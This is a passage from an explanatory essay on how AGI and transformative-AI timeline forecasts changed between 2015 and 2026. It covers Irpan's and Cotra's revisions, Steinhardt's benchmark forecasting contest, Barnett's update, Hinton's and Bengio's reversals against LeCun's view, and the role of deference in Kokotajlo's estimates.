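The general system Brundage was watching for began to look possible in mid-2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next piece of text, but users found that it could write stories and simple computer code if they worded their requests well.

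GPT-3 was much the same as GPT-2 but larger, so it gave forecasters a reason to take seriously the scaling hypothesis, the view that making existing kinds of AI much bigger, with more computing power and data, will be enough for AGI. The rival view is that scaling will stop working before it produces AGI, and researchers will then need new ideas that could take a long time to find. MIRI had moved towards the scaling hypothesis after AlphaGo but published no figures. Between 2020 and 2024, several forecasters published figures and their reasons for changing them.

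### Irpan's three forecasts

Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher who works on robots, made a forecast in 2015 and revised it in August 2020. *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020) defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds humans at at least 95% of economically valuable work. He kept that definition when he revised his forecast again in January 2024.

| Chance of AGI | 2015 forecast | 2020 forecast | 2024 forecast |
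|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 | 2028 |
| 25% | not given | not given | 2035 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 | 2070 |

Irpan said in 2020 that he had picked the exact years by gut feeling and that readers should focus more on his reasons. He revised his forecast partly because he now thought the 2015 version was absurdly lopsided. It had put 40% of the probability on the five years from 2045 to 2050 and another 40% on the next twenty. Machine learning had also surprised him more often than he expected, in both directions, so he spread his forecast over a longer period.

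Irpan shortened his timeline by a few more years after reading Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay. He had put off reading it because he thought he knew its contents from his friends' summaries, but they had left out the part he found most useful, a warning against judging the distance to AGI by current tools. He realized he had made this mistake himself. Tools improve in many small ways, and the gains multiply, so ten separate improvements of 26% produce a tenfold gain.

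He had also expected a shortage of labelled data to hold the field back. In 2015 most successful systems learned from examples that people had labelled by hand. Labelling ten times as much data takes ten times as many people, unlike building a model ten times larger. By 2020 methods that learn from unlabelled data had improved much faster than he expected, and GPT-3 had learned from web pages that nobody had checked sentence by sentence. Irpan had already changed his dates before people started experimenting with GPT-3, but its results were better than he expected and prompted him to explain the change in public.

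His last reason was about computing power. In 2015 he guessed that half of the progress towards AGI would come from more computing power and half from better algorithms. He changed the split to 65% and 35% in 2020, and to 80% and 20% in 2024. He called the split a "horrid simplification", but it affects the dates because the two inputs grow at different speeds. New ideas depend on the number of researchers, whereas consumers worldwide pay for faster chips. If more of the progress comes from computing power, AGI should come sooner.

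By 2024 Irpan thought the evidence favoured the scaling hypothesis, but he moved only the early part of his forecast. He explained that AGI would take a while if scaling stopped working and probably wouldn't take long if it kept working. His 2020 forecast implied a 44% chance that AGI would arrive between 2035 and 2045 if it hadn't arrived by 2035, and his 2024 forecast lowered that chance to 33%. The drop fits his explanation if the absence of AGI in 2035 would suggest that scaling had failed.

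But more confidence in scaling should also have moved his median earlier, because it makes AGI more likely by 2045 as well as by 2035. To keep the median at 2045, he would also have to expect AGI to take longer than he used to think if scaling fails, and he gave no reason for that. He may have left the median at 2045 because it is a round number.

### Trying to refute the best story for early AGI

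Irpan had tested his doubts in 2020 with an exercise he called "trying hard to say no". He assumed that AGI could arrive soon, wrote the most plausible account he could of how it would happen, and then considered how believable it was. Anyone confident that AGI is far away should be able to answer the best argument that it is near, or at least the best one they can think of.

In Irpan's story, someone builds an app on a model at least as large as GPT-3, and it makes people much more productive. Businesses pay for it, and the revenue attracts investment, which buys hardware for even larger models. Researchers focus on the few methods that keep improving with scale, which speeds up progress further. In 2020, Irpan concluded that this was unlikely because so many things had to go right.

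Most of the steps in Irpan's story had happened by 2024. ChatGPT had attracted a huge number of users and many competitors, investors were spending billions on hardware and staff, and nearly everyone was using the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. Irpan admitted that ChatGPT wasn't the huge productivity booster he had described, though people found it useful enough to pay for. Because he had written the story down in advance, he could see how much of what he had doubted had happened. The steps that came true were mostly commercial. They made it less likely that scaling would stop for lack of money, but they couldn't show that a large enough model would be AGI.

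When Irpan repeated the exercise in 2024, a shortage of data was the obstacle that worried him most. AI companies had already trained on most of the public internet, so their models might have to generate new training material themselves. AlphaGo Zero had done this by playing against itself, but Irpan remembered that self-play had failed almost everywhere outside games. He expected something like it to work for language models, though he didn't know when, and he found the story harder to refute than before.

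He also answered objections from readers of his drafts. One was that progress since 2020 had been unusually fast because researchers were combining existing good ideas, and that it would slow once they had used them up. Irpan agreed that fewer such ideas were left, but thought nobody could tell when the next set would appear. Another was that his definition of AGI includes physical work, and very little training data comes from robots. He accepted that this would probably limit AI at real-world tasks, though he hoped models could generate some of the missing data.

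In 2020, Irpan wrote that GPT-3 had no notion of intent, and that adding one by changing its training would probably be very difficult. He was clearly wrong about the difficulty, because further training on examples of instructions and good responses was enough to make a language model act as if it understood what the user wanted. A model about a hundredth of GPT-3's size did better after this training than GPT-3 did without it. Irpan concluded that he had been right about the importance of scale but had overestimated how many new ideas people would need to make use of it. He doesn't appear to have published a newer forecast.

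### Cotra's forecast from training compute

Irpan disliked forecasts that estimate the computing power of the human brain, extend the trend in computer hardware, and predict AGI for when the hardware matches the brain. Ajeya Cotra published a much more careful version of that idea in September 2020, in a draft report on "biological anchors". She asked how much it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks that humans do, and when somebody would be able to afford it. Holden Karnofsky, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, summarized the report in *Where AI forecasting stands today* on Cold Takes.

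She was forecasting transformative AI, which she defined by its effect on the economy. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she said it would make the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

Cotra first estimated how much computation the brain does and used this to choose a model size, N. She then worked out how much training data a model of that size would need. Scaling laws, which are measured relationships between model size, data and performance, suggested at the time that the data should grow in proportion to N^0.8. She also had to allow for the effective horizon length, H, which is roughly how much experience the model needs for each example it learns from. It is about one second for a model that predicts text, but could be hours for a model that has to practise learning difficult skills. (METR's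 time horizon is a different measure.) Putting these together,

training computation ∝ H × N × N^0.8 = H × N^1.8.

Since nobody knew the right values, Cotra combined this estimate with others, including one based on all the computation that animal brains had done over the course of evolution. She then projected how much computation the largest training run could use in each future year, based on how much companies would spend, how cheap computing power would become and how much more efficiently researchers would learn to use it. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by the writer Scott Alexander, she expected these factors together to produce growth of about 3.6-fold a year.

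The calculation gave a median of about 2050, close to Cotra's overall view. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her best guess alongside two other estimates she published, a conservative one with a median of 2090 and an aggressive one with a median of 2040. The estimates relied mostly on the scaling hypothesis. Cotra gave an 80% chance that 2020 methods could produce a transformative model with a large but not astronomical amount of computation.

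### Why Cotra revised in 2022

Two years later Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median to what had been her aggressive estimate.

| Transformative AI | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Chance by 2050 | 50% | 60% |
| Median | about 2050 | about 2040 |

Cotra calculated the likelihood ratio that this change implied. Her odds of transformative AI by 2036 roughly tripled, from 15:85 to 35:65. Irpan's odds of AGI by 2035 also tripled between 2020 and 2024, from 1:9 to 1:3. Cotra's odds for 2050 rose by only half, so she too had changed her mind mostly about the early dates.

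Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, without saying how many years each accounted for. The most important was that she now thought AI could be transformative with fewer abilities. In 2020 she had imagined that a transformative model would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most of the work of machine learning researchers would be enough. If human researchers needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, and AI assistants made them ten times faster, they would need only one year. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them. This reason was an argument rather than a new result, and Cotra credited it to her discussions with other researchers.

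Her next reason, which followed from the first, was that a transformative model might not need to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently. She had assumed that it would, and that training this ability would require long horizons. She hadn't seen any evidence that this kind of training was starting to need less compute. But a model that writes code for AI research would be doing work similar to the huge amount of code it had trained on, so it might not need the ability, and its training examples could be short. Even in the short-horizon part of her 2020 forecast, Cotra had used an average H of about 32 seconds. She now gave significant weight to an H of about one second, as for GPT-3, which reduces training compute by a factor of 32 at a given model size.

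She also expected a feedback effect that she had left out of her 2020 trend lines. If AI products made money, companies would spend more on hardware and research, and AI systems might do some of the research.

She listed actual progress in AI below these arguments. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, but she had already thought this 80% likely, so she became only modestly more confident. Some benchmark scores had risen much faster than forecasters expected, and she wasn't sure how much that should count. A dollar in 2020 also bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had estimated. That difference equals about eight years of the hardware progress she projected. But spending was growing and algorithms were improving too, and the combined growth of 3.6-fold a year would make up a factor of ten in a little under two years.

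In 2022, however, DeepMind researchers published the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which implied that data should grow in proportion to N instead of N^0.8. A model ten times larger would then need ten times as much data, not 6.3 times. Cotra had fixed the size of her model by comparing it with the brain, so for her this meant that training would take more compute and transformative AI would arrive later. Some of her readers thought AI should come sooner, because the paper had found a way to reach a given level of performance with less compute. Which conclusion applies depends on whether AGI requires a particular model size or a particular level of performance. Irpan considered the same result in 2024 and decided that it hardly affected his timelines.

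Readers also noticed that Cotra's yearly chances of transformative AI rose and fell oddly. Her forecast implied a chance of nearly 4% a year between 2036 and 2040, but only 1% a year in the 2040s. She agreed that she might smooth the numbers if she thought about them more, but defended the general shape. She argued that companies were increasing their AI spending very quickly and couldn't do so for long unless transformative AI appeared, so it was most likely to arrive during the boom. Irpan's 2024 forecast has a similar shape for a similar reason.

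Cotra was unusually open about the opposing pressures on her judgement. A large revision would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable, which gave her a reason to revise too slowly. But most people around her believed in short timelines and had told her for two years that hers were too long, while almost nobody had told her they were too short.

### The error in the 2020 forecast

Alexander thinks Cotra was right about most of the difficult questions. AI did improve through more computing power, and companies spent roughly what she expected. He thinks her date is too late mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress, the rate at which researchers reduce the computation needed for the same result. She had assumed about 30% a year, and later data from Epoch put it at about 200%. Computing power also grew slightly faster than she had assumed, so the combined growth was 10.7-fold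 a year instead of 3.6-fold. Astral Codex Ten describes the distance to AGI in her forecast as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. Covering that distance takes 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold.

Cotra had based her estimate mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. That rate implied efficiency gains of only about 70% a year, and she assumed even slower progress for a transformative model because researchers can't directly practise a task that no model has ever done. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 program was easy by 2019. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of her forecast than on any other.

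None of the reasons in her 2022 revision directly corrected this rate, though correcting it would have moved her date in the same direction. One reader asked whether she still believed the rate, since newer data suggested that efficiency was doubling every year. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into a 2023 model that Tom Davidson had developed from hers, it gave a date of 2030.

Cotra said that further large changes to her 2040 estimate wouldn't surprise her. Her median of 13 years in the November 2023 dialogue was still much longer than Kokotajlo's 4 years. Cotra and colleagues wrote that he expected training to need much less computation than she did, partly because he trusted the comparison with the brain less.

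### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

The evidence of fast benchmark progress on Cotra's list came from a forecasting contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, set up in August 2021. His research group paid for the contest, which ran on the forecasting site Hypermind. There, 60 to 70 people predicted the best AI score on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave a probability distribution as well as a single number. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of mathematics problems that most people can't solve, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to professional level. The other two tested whether AI could recognize actions in videos and classify images altered to fool it.

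| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected it to reach 52% in 2025, but it nearly reached that level in 2022. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the result.

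Steinhardt had been surprised too. In 2021 he thought the forecast of 52% for 2025 was remarkably high, and it led him to expect faster progress in AI. When his group released MATH, it had written that scores were rising very slowly with model size and that real progress would probably need better algorithms. He guessed that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse than the contestants, although he had no written predictions from them to check.

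*Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) considers whether the contestants were bad at forecasting. Prizes averaged only about $20 a question, and the website limited how wide a distribution contestants could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without those limits. Samotsvety's forecast was for the MATH score in 2026, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their distribution. Steinhardt concluded that the progress really was surprising. He later gave a talk on what people should and shouldn't take from it. Lifland, who had entered the contest and missed badly on MATH, moved his own AI timeline the same month.

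### Why a failed forecast counts for more

A failed forecast like this is stronger evidence than being impressed by an AI system afterwards. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the result under each hypothesis, and writing these probabilities down beforehand prevents the forecaster from changing them later. Otherwise, the forecaster has to reconstruct them after learning the result, which usually seems more predictable by then.

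Suppose two forecasters in 2021 each give an 80% chance to "slow progress" and 20% to "fast progress". Both think a MATH score of 50% within a year has a 2% chance if progress is slow and a 20% chance if it is fast, but only one writes this down. When the score arrives, her probability of fast progress rises to 71%. The other misremembers having given the score a 10% chance under slow progress, so his probability rises only to 33%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much misremembering an expectation can shrink an update. Memory can also exaggerate a surprise, and a written forecast prevents that too.

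A contest also fixes in advance which results will count. The GPT-3 demonstrations that people shared in 2020 were the most impressive of many attempts, and some would have looked amazing whether or not AGI was close. Steinhardt's group chose its four benchmarks before anyone knew the scores, so it had to report the one on which AI did worse than expected.

Even so, the contest tested forecasts about exams, not AGI. The MATH result came out on the day of the deadline, so a one-day delay would have made the miss look much smaller. One of Steinhardt's readers argued that the contestants should have been less certain, because few people had yet tried to do well on MATH and scores on new benchmarks often jump. On another language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7% to 49% within a year. An earlier review of AI questions on Metaculus had also found weak evidence that forecasters expected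 more progress than occurred.

A reader of Cotra's post pointed out that the record scores on MATH and MMLU came mostly from familiar techniques and an enormous amount of computation. The scores are therefore better evidence for the scaling hypothesis than for a sudden run of new ideas. They also contradicted what Steinhardt's group had written about MATH a year earlier.

Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU in July 2022. His *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) compared them with those of other experts and forecasters and found that the experts had done well this time. If people who had just been badly wrong about a benchmark could predict it a year later, they had learned something about the speed of progress from their first miss.

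### Barnett's reversal

In April 2022 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, publicly offered to bet against people with short timelines. By December he had changed his mind. Barnett (2022), in *Updating my AI timelines*, gave a median of about 2047 for transformative AI and a most likely year of around 2035. He called the change substantial but didn't state his earlier median, so the size of the change in years is unknown.

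He gave six reasons:

- Language models had less trouble than he expected with long chains of reasoning, where one mistake can ruin the answer.
- He had built a forecasting model, and its median was 2037. He didn't trust it much, but he trusted it more than his intuition, which had suggested much later dates.
- He had thought more about how AI could speed up AI research.
- He had underestimated the benefits of scaling, and the possibility that companies would soon spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training.
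- Almost everyone else was moving to shorter timelines, apart from people who already had them and a few others such as Robin Hanson.
- He now expected regulation to delay transformative AI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20.

The fifth reason risks double counting, as Lifland's 2024 revision did. Barnett said he had allowed for a bandwagon effect but did not say how large an allowance he had made.

The last reason helps explain why his median was later than Cotra's. Barnett defined transformative AI as world economic growth above 30% a year, or something equally significant. Cotra's criterion, an economy that doubles every two and a half years, implies growth of about 32% a year, so they were forecasting nearly the same event. But Barnett's median of 2047 allowed for regulation, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that his whole approach was wrong. Without these, he would have weakly favored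 a date before 2039. Cotra's 2020 report had deliberately left out events that might interrupt AI research. If her 2022 forecast did the same, the two hardly disagreed about the technology.

Barnett's first reason was based mostly on ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a few days earlier. He told a commenter that it had changed his mind more than almost anything else he had seen from a language model. His earlier conversations with GPT-3 had been incoherent, and ChatGPT convinced him that he had been bad at writing prompts. He didn't think ChatGPT had major new abilities, but another commenter disagreed, because an earlier version had often failed simple questions about cause and effect that ChatGPT answered easily.

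If ChatGPT was a real improvement on GPT-3, it was evidence that AI was advancing quickly. If GPT-3 could already do most of the same things, AI had been further along in 2020 than Barnett thought, and ChatGPT was weaker evidence of fast progress. Barnett admitted he could have known this sooner, since he had once built a model that predicted human-level language models by 2030 and hadn't believed it. He published his newer forecasting model in February 2023 so that others could check its assumptions.

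## Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio change their estimates in 2023

ChatGPT also changed the minds of Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who had helped invent the methods behind it. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio both said that AI might match or surpass humans within about twenty years, after years of expecting it to take much longer. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, didn't change his mind.

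### How far the estimates moved

In 2015 Hinton told a group of researchers that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070", according to a *New Yorker* article that New Savanna (2015) quotes. He gave his next well-known estimate in a CBS interview, which Lifeboat Foundation (2023) dates to 1 March 2023, two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. Futurism quotes him as saying that "until quite recently" he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and now thought it might take 20 years or less. By May he was giving a range of 5 to 20 years in a *Guardian* interview that Technology Times reprinted. He added that he wouldn't rule out a year or two, or a hundred years.

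Bengio published his figures in two pieces on his website, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* and *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*.

| Forecast | Milestone | Earlier estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, March 2023 | General-purpose AI | 20 to 50 years | 20 years or less |
| Hinton, May 2023 | AI more intelligent than humans | not given | 5 to 20 years |
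| Bengio's FAQ, 2023 | Superhuman AI | 20 to 100 years | 5 to 20 years (95% confidence) |
| Bengio's essay, August 2023 | Human-level AI | "decades to centuries" | 5 to 20 years (90% confidence) |

Hinton's "20 to 50 years" meant roughly 2043 to 2073. If he meant the same thing by AI in 2015 and 2023, his earliest plausible date had already moved 27 years closer before the change he announced. He may equally have been speaking loosely both times.

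If Bengio's old range of 20 to 100 years and his new range of 5 to 20 years were both 90% intervals, with 5% of the probability on each side, his chance of superhuman AI within 20 years rose from 5% to 95%. That requires a likelihood ratio of 361, meaning evidence 361 times as likely if superhuman AI is within 20 years as if it is further off. Cotra's and Irpan's revisions for the mid-2030s required a ratio of about three. It is hard to believe that any chatbot was evidence as strong as Bengio's revision required, so he was probably much too confident in either the old range or the new one. He also wrote in the FAQ that superhuman AI could still take decades, which doesn't fit well with a 5% chance of its taking more than 20 years.

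In April 2025 Hinton gave a new range of 4 to 19 years, or 2029 to 2044, which was a year later at both ends than his May 2023 range of 2028 to 2043. PPC Land called the new range a significant acceleration, and it was shorter than his estimate of "20 years or less". Hinton also said that AI had developed faster than he expected and that there was a good chance of superintelligence within ten years, so he may have come to think the earlier dates in his range were more likely.

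### Hinton's joke and his argument about copies

Hinton later said that "a combination of two things" had changed his mind about the danger. In the interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, the first thing he named was chatbots that could explain why a joke was funny, especially Google's, which came before OpenAI's. He had always treated this ability as a test of whether a system really understood. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* identifies the Google system as PaLM, a language model from 2022.

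ChatGPT passed the same test on one of Hinton's own jokes. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) describes how Hinton replied to an interview request with "Fox News is an oxy moron" and asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. ChatGPT answered that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. When Hinton pointed out the space before "moron", ChatGPT astonished him by adding that the sentence also implied Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin.

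His other reason was theoretical. People can run many copies of a digital network on different computers, and each copy can learn from different data. Each works out how it would change its weights, the strengths of its connections, and all of them then adopt the average change. With n copies, the update is

new weights = old weights + (change₁ + change₂ + … + changeₙ) / n,

so every copy learns from what all the others saw. People have to pass on knowledge by talking, which Bengio puts at 39 bits a second. At that speed, and with 16 bits per weight, dictating the weights of a trillion-connection network would take about 13,000 years.

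The abstract of Hinton's May 2023 Cambridge lecture, in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), contrasts digital computing with analog computing, which is closer to how a brain works. An analog computer could use very little power by exploiting the quirks of its hardware, but its knowledge would be lost when that hardware failed unless another machine had slowly learned to imitate it. Digital networks can also learn by backpropagation, the standard way to work out how to adjust each weight, which scales better than any known method for analog hardware. Hinton concluded that digital systems were probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge.

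All of this was known before 2023, and engineers had been training networks on many machines at once for years. Hinton had believed that making AI more like the brain would make it smarter. He told Lazarus, who interviewed him for *The Spectator*, that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had thought brains were better. He changed his mind when he noticed a consequence of something he already knew. That kind of change, like correcting an error in a model, doesn't fit neatly into Bayes' rule.

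Hinton's comparison of network sizes bears more directly on when AI will catch up with people than the copying argument, which mostly concerns how far AI will surpass them afterward. He told the New Statesman that ChatGPT had about a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion. Yet Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* covers a talk in which he claimed that such models know a thousand times as much as a person. If AGI can be much smaller than a brain, forecasts that base the model's size on the brain's, as Cotra's did, will predict too late a date. Under her 2020 formula, a model 1/100 the size needs about 1/4,000 as much training computation.

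Hinton's comparison shows that relatively few connections can store a great many facts, but it doesn't show that a digital network learns more than a brain from the same experience, because language models have read far more than any person could. It also doesn't show that knowing many facts is enough to do original research.

### Bengio and the missing reasoning

Bengio had publicly doubted short timelines. In a 2017 TED talk he said machines were still "very, very far" from understanding the world as well as a two-year-old does. His own research aimed to close part of that gap by giving neural networks "system 2" abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning as opposed to quick intuition.

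When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found questions it answered incoherently and concluded that it was still a long way from system 2, or deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two he was paying more attention to how often it did well. It had largely mastered language and was close to passing the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for human in conversation. He told the New Statesman that he hadn't expected this to happen for decades.

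GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better. Bengio thought OpenAI had probably achieved this with more computing power, longer training and more or better data, without new design principles, though this was an educated guess because OpenAI hadn't published the design. He had also been working for over two years on a method that might supply the missing reasoning. If scale was supplying part of it and research like his could supply the rest, the wait might be only a few years.

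Bengio accepted only part of the scaling hypothesis. He agreed in the FAQ that AI still lacked "fundamental pieces", but he now thought fewer were missing and that the billions of dollars ChatGPT's success had attracted would help researchers find them sooner. Much of his estimate depended on whether ideas like his own would work, which researchers don't always judge well.

### What using the systems could add

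By mid-2022 a specialist could already have read about much of this. The MATH score had passed 50% in June. Google had published examples of PaLM explaining jokes its developers had written, so Hinton's Fox News joke wasn't the first evidence that a language model could explain a new joke.

Using a system yourself shows how reliable it is, which hand-picked examples can't. Suppose a reliable model answers 80% of a user's questions well and an unreliable one answers 30% well. If the user asks ten unrelated questions and gets eight good answers, that result is about 200 times as likely with the reliable model as with the unreliable one. A benchmark can also measure reliability, but only on the kinds of question it contains.

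This explanation fits Bengio's account fairly well. He looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some, then learned through longer use how uncommon they were. It fits Hinton less well, since Google's earlier systems had already impressed him and his argument about copies didn't depend on using a chatbot. In either case, estimating a date for AGI from ChatGPT's reliability in conversation takes a further argument.

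ChatGPT's popularity was also new information. The chatbot reached 100 million users within two months, and no research paper could have shown this demand in advance. However, the demand was evidence about future investment, and anyone who read a newspaper could learn of it as easily as Hinton or Bengio.

Bengio's essay offers some support for another explanation, that people revise late, when evidence they already have becomes vivid. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which warns about losing control of superhuman AI, and understood the argument without digesting "what it meant emotionally". He says he was "looking the other way" because it is painful to think that one's life's work might be destructive. Time reports that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

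But Russell's book was about danger, and Bengio's reluctance to face that danger explains why he carried on with his research more directly than why he thought human-level AI was decades away. The two are connected, since a distant date made the danger easier to ignore, which gave someone reluctant to face it a motive to keep believing the date was distant. If he could have foreseen that a polished chatbot would change his mind, conservation of expected evidence implies that he should have started revising his estimate when the research papers came out.

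Hinton's feelings seem to have lagged behind his beliefs. He told the New Statesman that he believed what he was saying about AI intellectually but not emotionally, because it was "too awful". When asked why his 2015 estimate hadn't alarmed him, he said that people care much more about things that will happen in their children's lifetimes. By this account, the closer date caused his alarm, which explains why he spoke out when he did but not why he changed his estimate.

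Both men also gave these accounts after the event. Neither had written down how likely he thought a system like ChatGPT was by 2022, so, unlike with Steinhardt's contestants, there is no forecast to compare with their surprise.

### LeCun's reading of the same systems

LeCun has "no doubt" that superhuman AI will eventually exist. But in April 2023 he wrote that machines were still "missing something big", because babies and animals understand how the world works and AI systems don't.

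His case is strongest as an objection to the tests that impressed his colleagues. Explaining a joke is good evidence of general intelligence in a person because it requires knowing a lot about the world. A language model trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it about jokes, might pass the test and still be unable to learn to clear a table. If that training produces fluent conversation whether AGI is near or far, fluent conversation is little evidence either way. ChatGPT also hadn't met Bengio's 2017 standard of matching a two-year-old.

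Hinton rejected the idea that a system has to act on the world to understand it, remarking that astrophysicists can't act on black holes. His example shows that people can understand some things from data alone, but astrophysicists grew up handling objects, so it doesn't show that a mind could start with only text.

Roger Grosse, Hinton's colleague at Toronto, replied more convincingly that the flaws in current systems were a matter of degree, because each generation had improved very regularly as companies added data and computing power. GPT-4's progress in reasoning somewhat supports his view, since that progress would have been less likely if reasoning needed a component that language models lack. It is weaker evidence about physical understanding, which text-based tests hardly measure.

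In 2026 LeCun still maintains that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. That view is compatible with a fairly short timeline, because researchers could soon build a different kind of system. In 2023 Bengio also thought that pieces were missing, so he and LeCun disagreed largely about how long it would take to find them.

### How other people used the reversals

Other people soon cited Hinton's change of mind as evidence in their own arguments. Fortune (2023) described him as having "serious second thoughts about the fruits of his labors". Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* reports that the *New York Times* editorial board asked him to help design its policies on AI-generated material. Obsolete recounts that in May 2023 he and Bengio were the lead signatories of a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

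The BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, and the newsletter item *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks* repeated the claim. Bengio denies saying this. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers on the idea that AI was useful to humanity. Marcus, in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, objected to Hinton's claim on the programme that neural networks now "work well", though he granted that generative AI works better than most people expected.

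The coverage also tended to treat a shorter timeline and a greater danger as the same thing. Bengio separated them in his FAQ with a rough formula for the risk of catastrophe:

risk = P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D).

P_A is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford. P_B is the chance that someone then gives it a catastrophic goal, P_C is the chance that someone's instructions make it dangerously misaligned, and P_D is the chance that existing defences are enough. ChatGPT was mainly evidence about P_A. Someone could accept Bengio's dates and still expect little danger if they trusted existing defences.

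If someone has already used the same chatbots and read the same papers as Hinton, his astonishment adds little to their case for a shorter timeline, because they would be counting the same evidence twice. Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind can still add evidence when they reflect things only they knew, such as how Google's systems behaved before the public could try them, or how promising Bengio's unfinished work on reasoning looked. Bengio's revision also carries some extra weight because he had reasons to resist it.

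However, both men had just found their earlier forecasts badly wrong, and their skill at building neural networks had not made them good at predicting dates. Their changes of mind weren't independent either, since they were in touch and Bengio's essay relies on Hinton's Cambridge lecture. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not change his mind, and his view should count as evidence too.

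LeCun, an old friend of Hinton's, treated the speed of the reversal as a reason to doubt it, tweeting that "Geoff only started thinking about these things a couple of months ago". That is a fair reason to give Hinton's dates less weight, but his argument about copies rests on technical facts that readers can check for themselves.

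## Conversations with other researchers as a reason to revise

Most people learned of Hinton's change of mind from the news and couldn't ask him about it. Researchers who forecast AI can question each other directly, and several have cited conversations as a reason for changing their timelines. In a conversation, a forecaster may hear an argument, a correction or some private information. Sometimes they learn only that someone they respect disagrees, and if they move towards that person's view for this reason alone, they are deferring. Deference can be sensible, but outsiders can hardly check it because they have no argument or fact to examine.

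### What a conversation can supply

Of these reasons to revise, an argument is the easiest to defend, because someone who understands it no longer has to trust whoever made it. Kokotajlo credited the move in his forecast from 2027 to 2028 mainly to an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic, and anyone who doubted the move could examine that argument.

A correction can also be checked, though it may change less than it seems to. In the November 2023 dialogue between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, the moderator, Oliver Habryka, suggested that algorithms had hardly improved in recent years and that nearly all the progress came from more computing power. Erdil replied that better algorithms had probably kept doubling the effective value of a given amount of computation about once a year, and Kokotajlo and Cotra agreed. Habryka answered that he had been thinking of one doubling a year as not very much.

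Private information is harder to use, because the person who has it often can't share it. Kokotajlo was then working on a team at OpenAI that made its models more capable. Cotra and colleagues record that he thought the team could go about ten times faster with an AI that did the work of a remote engineer. He also thought many fairly easy improvements to algorithms remained, but he was hesitant to describe them. Cotra and Erdil therefore heard his conclusion without most of the evidence for it, and how far they should have revised their timelines depended on how well he judged things they couldn't see.

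Lifland's move to 2035 in 2024, which he only half remembers, came after he spent time around people with shorter timelines and may have been mostly deference to them. In 2021 he had kept his median at 2060 partly because, according to AI Futures Project, he assumed that people interested in AI and AI safety were biased towards short timelines, or had entered the field because they already believed in them. If that was a good reason to discount their views then, he still had some reason to discount them in 2024.

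In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a more precise account of deferring to other researchers. He was estimating how fast "coding uplift" was growing, meaning the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecast extrapolates uplift minus one. Surveys of Anthropic's employees had put uplift at 1.25 and then, seven months later, at 4. Uplift minus one had grown from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. The later survey covered Mythos Preview, a model above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months instead because, AI Futures Project explains, he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, whose subjective sense was that the doubling time was longer.

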